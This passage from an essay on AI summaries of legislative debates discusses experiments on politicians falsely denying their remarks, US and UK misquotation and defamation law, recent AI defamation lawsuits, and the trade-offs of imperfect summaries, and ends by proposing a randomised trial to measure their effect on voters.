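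When the report was written, denials that appealed to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations, and denials that tried to rally supporters raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to 32–34%. Even people from the opposing party became more favourable. When the report was a video, three of four tests found no significant gain.

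This is also some evidence that reported words affect how voters judge a politician, since people who had a reason to doubt the remark judged the speaker more favourably. The evidence is indirect because every group in the study saw the remark.

The last experiment asked people whether the politician "really said" the words. Without a denial, 44% thought so, compared with 36% and 35% after the two denials. Earlier experiments asked a vaguer question and found no clear change in belief. Part of the liar's dividend may therefore come from something else, such as approval of a politician who stands up to the media.

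Claiming misinformation also won politicians 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising did. But it did not win significantly more than a plain denial, which politicians could use long before anyone worried about AI. The experiments therefore show that politicians can gain support by lying about what they said, but not that fear of fakes has made such lies more effective.

None of the denials blamed an AI summary. That excuse might be more believable than a claim of a faked video, because it has sometimes been true. But words spoken in a legislature are easier to verify than most, because there is a transcript and often a recording. In a further experiment by the same team, fact-checking removed the politicians' gain. A link from each quotation to the record would let readers check for themselves. Politicians whom an AI system has misquoted need that link just as much, because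 their honest denials would sound the same as false ones.

### What the law covers

The leading US case on misquotation concerns Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst whom the journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed for *The New Yorker*. She quoted him as saying he was "like an intellectual gigolo". That phrase was not on the tapes, though he had said that two senior figures in his field felt he was "a private asset but a public liability".

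In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that even a deliberate alteration of a speaker's words is not false in the relevant sense unless it causes "a material change in the meaning". The Court rejected Masson's argument that any change beyond grammar and syntax should count as false. It also rejected a lower court's rule protecting any "rational interpretation" of what a speaker said. It ruled that a jury could find a material change in five of the six disputed passages.

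Much of the court's reasoning applies to AI summaries. Readers take words in quotation marks to be the speaker's own and not a writer's interpretation, which gives the words more authority. Readers are also especially ready to believe a quotation that damages its supposed speaker. Under the court's test, changing Hale's "the average commuter" to "every commuter" is probably material, but changing Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" probably isn't.

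The court also noted that an exact quotation can distort meaning when it appears out of context. LexPlug's *Price v. Stossel* summarises a later case about this kind of distortion. Price had spoken in a sermon as a hypothetical character, but a television clip made him appear to boast about his own wealth. The trial court compared the clip with Price's actual wealth and found it substantially true. The appeals court ruled that the clip should be compared with what he had meant in the sermon. In effect, the appeals court tested the clip for faithfulness, whereas the trial court had tested it for factuality. By the appeals court's standard, the clipped line from Okoro would be a false statement about him.

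Okoro would still be unlikely to win a lawsuit, because he would have to show that the falsehood harmed his reputation, and offering to vote for a bill is not disgraceful. American public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Masson failed on this point because, according to MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a second jury found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but did not find recklessness.

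British law has a defence for people who report debates, because a newspaper could otherwise be sued for defamation if it repeated accusations that MPs are free to make in Parliament. The *Defamation Act 1996* protects a "fair and accurate report of proceedings in public of a legislature", and *Statements having qualified privilege* (2021), a schedule to Scotland's newer act, uses the same words. This "qualified" privilege fails if the publisher acted with malice. An older statute protects extracts and abstracts of Parliament's own publications if whoever printed them acted in good faith and without malice.

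A publisher could lose this protection by publishing an unfaithful AI summary. Suppose Okoro says that a bus company "may have falsified" its accounts, and Hale replies that auditors have cleared it. A summary that drops "may have" would not be accurate, and one that leaves out Hale's reply might not be fair. The bus company could then sue a newspaper that published the summary.

Courts have begun to hear cases about false statements from AI systems, but the best-known ones don't concern misquoted speeches. *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 報新聞, reviews five disputes as they stood in mid-November 2026. The closest to a parliamentary summary is Mark Walters's case against OpenAI. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint, and it falsely wrote that the complaint accused Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly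 because the journalist had not believed the claim and Walters could not prove negligence or harm.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, was the only elected politician among the five. ChatGPT falsely described him as having gone to prison for bribery in a scandal he had exposed. His lawyers gave OpenAI notice in 2023, but he never sued. A solar company in Minnesota sued Google over an AI summary that wrongly stated that the attorney general was prosecuting the company. A federal court returned the case to a state court in January 2026 without deciding whether the summary was defamatory.

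Other rulings have gone against Google. In July 2026 it lost a bid to end a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). The court has yet to decide whether Google is liable. It is hard to see how a plaintiff could prove that a language model knew a statement was false. Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026) describes Starbuck's theory of actual malice, in which the chatbot allegedly produced statements incriminating Google, as "sensational". In Germany, a court held Google liable for false claims in the AI summaries above its search results, and Google was challenging that ruling in June (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

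Even if plaintiffs regularly won, defamation law would do little for accountability, because it protects reputations, not what voters know. A summary in which Hale admits the overspend makes her look better than she deserves, so she has no reason to sue, and the voters it misleads cannot sue for defamation themselves. A summary that left Lindqvist out altogether would not defame her either.

### The case for imperfect summaries

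Few voters would see a faithful account of a debate even without AI summaries, though the accountability argument is based on comparing the summaries with one. Newspapers have habits of selection too, as the study of Obama's speeches found, and reporters misquoted politicians long before chatbots. Most debates get no press coverage. For a voter whose representative speaks mainly about rural buses, the alternative to an AI summary may be the full transcript or nothing. An imperfect summary with links to the record could be the first account of a debate this voter has read.

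Surveys suggest that people want this kind of help. In the BBC's survey, 47% instinctively agreed that news summaries help them understand complex topics. The Reuters Institute found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news ask follow-up questions, and 33% want news translated into their preferred language. Chatbot users who click through to a source are more likely to do so to verify what they read than people who click through from search engines or social media. But these figures don't measure what people learn.

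The disagreement depends on how many people a summary reaches, how many of them it misleads, and how harmful a false belief is compared with how useful a correct one is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 people would read the transcript of the bus debate and all of them would understand it correctly. If a summary attracts 200 readers, including those 10, and misleads 10% of them, then 180 people are correctly informed and 20 are misled. The summary adds 170 correct beliefs and 20 false ones, so it does more good than harm unless a false belief is more than 8.5 times as harmful as a correct one is useful.

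The result is much closer if the summary replaces journalism. Suppose that 160 of the 200 would otherwise have read a newspaper report that misled 5% of them, and the other 40 would have read nothing. The newspaper would have left 152 people correctly informed and 8 misled, so the summary adds 28 correct beliefs and 12 false ones. The summary is then worse than the newspaper if a false belief does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good. The case for imperfect summaries is therefore strongest for debates that journalists don't cover.

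The harm also depends on whether the errors favour anyone, which a count of readers doesn't measure. Random errors may partly cancel out over a parliamentary term, but the harm accumulates if a system regularly gives less coverage to the same kinds of speaker, as the European Parliament experiment suggests some systems do.

A legislature's published summary has an advantage over a chatbot's private answer, because members, journalists and opponents can all read it and demand a correction. The case for tolerating errors is much stronger when somebody can find them.

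### Evidence that would decide the question

A randomised trial in one legislature could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit several thousand voters and randomly assign them to four groups. After major debates over a few months, one group would receive an AI summary with links to the record, another the same summary after a person had corrected it, a third only a link to the record, and the fourth nothing. All the voters would follow the news as usual. At the end, the researchers would ask voters what their own representative had said and how well the representative was doing the job, then check the answers about what was said against the record.

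The analysis should count everyone who received a link, including those who never opened it, because the main argument for summaries is that more people will read them. Logs of who opened the links would be more reliable than asking people about their habits.

The case for publishing imperfect summaries would be stronger if voters who received uncorrected summaries knew more about their representatives than voters who received only a link or nothing, and held few additional false beliefs. The accountability argument would gain support if those voters were more confident but no more accurate, or if their false beliefs consistently helped some parties and hurt others. Comparing voters who received corrected summaries with those who received uncorrected ones would show how much harm the errors themselves had done.

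Researchers can't ethically plant false quotations before a real election, so the trial would need a separate experiment alongside it to test whether a particular error changes how people judge a politician. As Schiff and colleagues did, they could use politicians who have left office and tell participants the truth afterwards. One group would read a real remark, one an altered version, and one no remark. In a further version, the politician would dismiss the real remark as an AI mistake, and half the participants would get a link to the recording.
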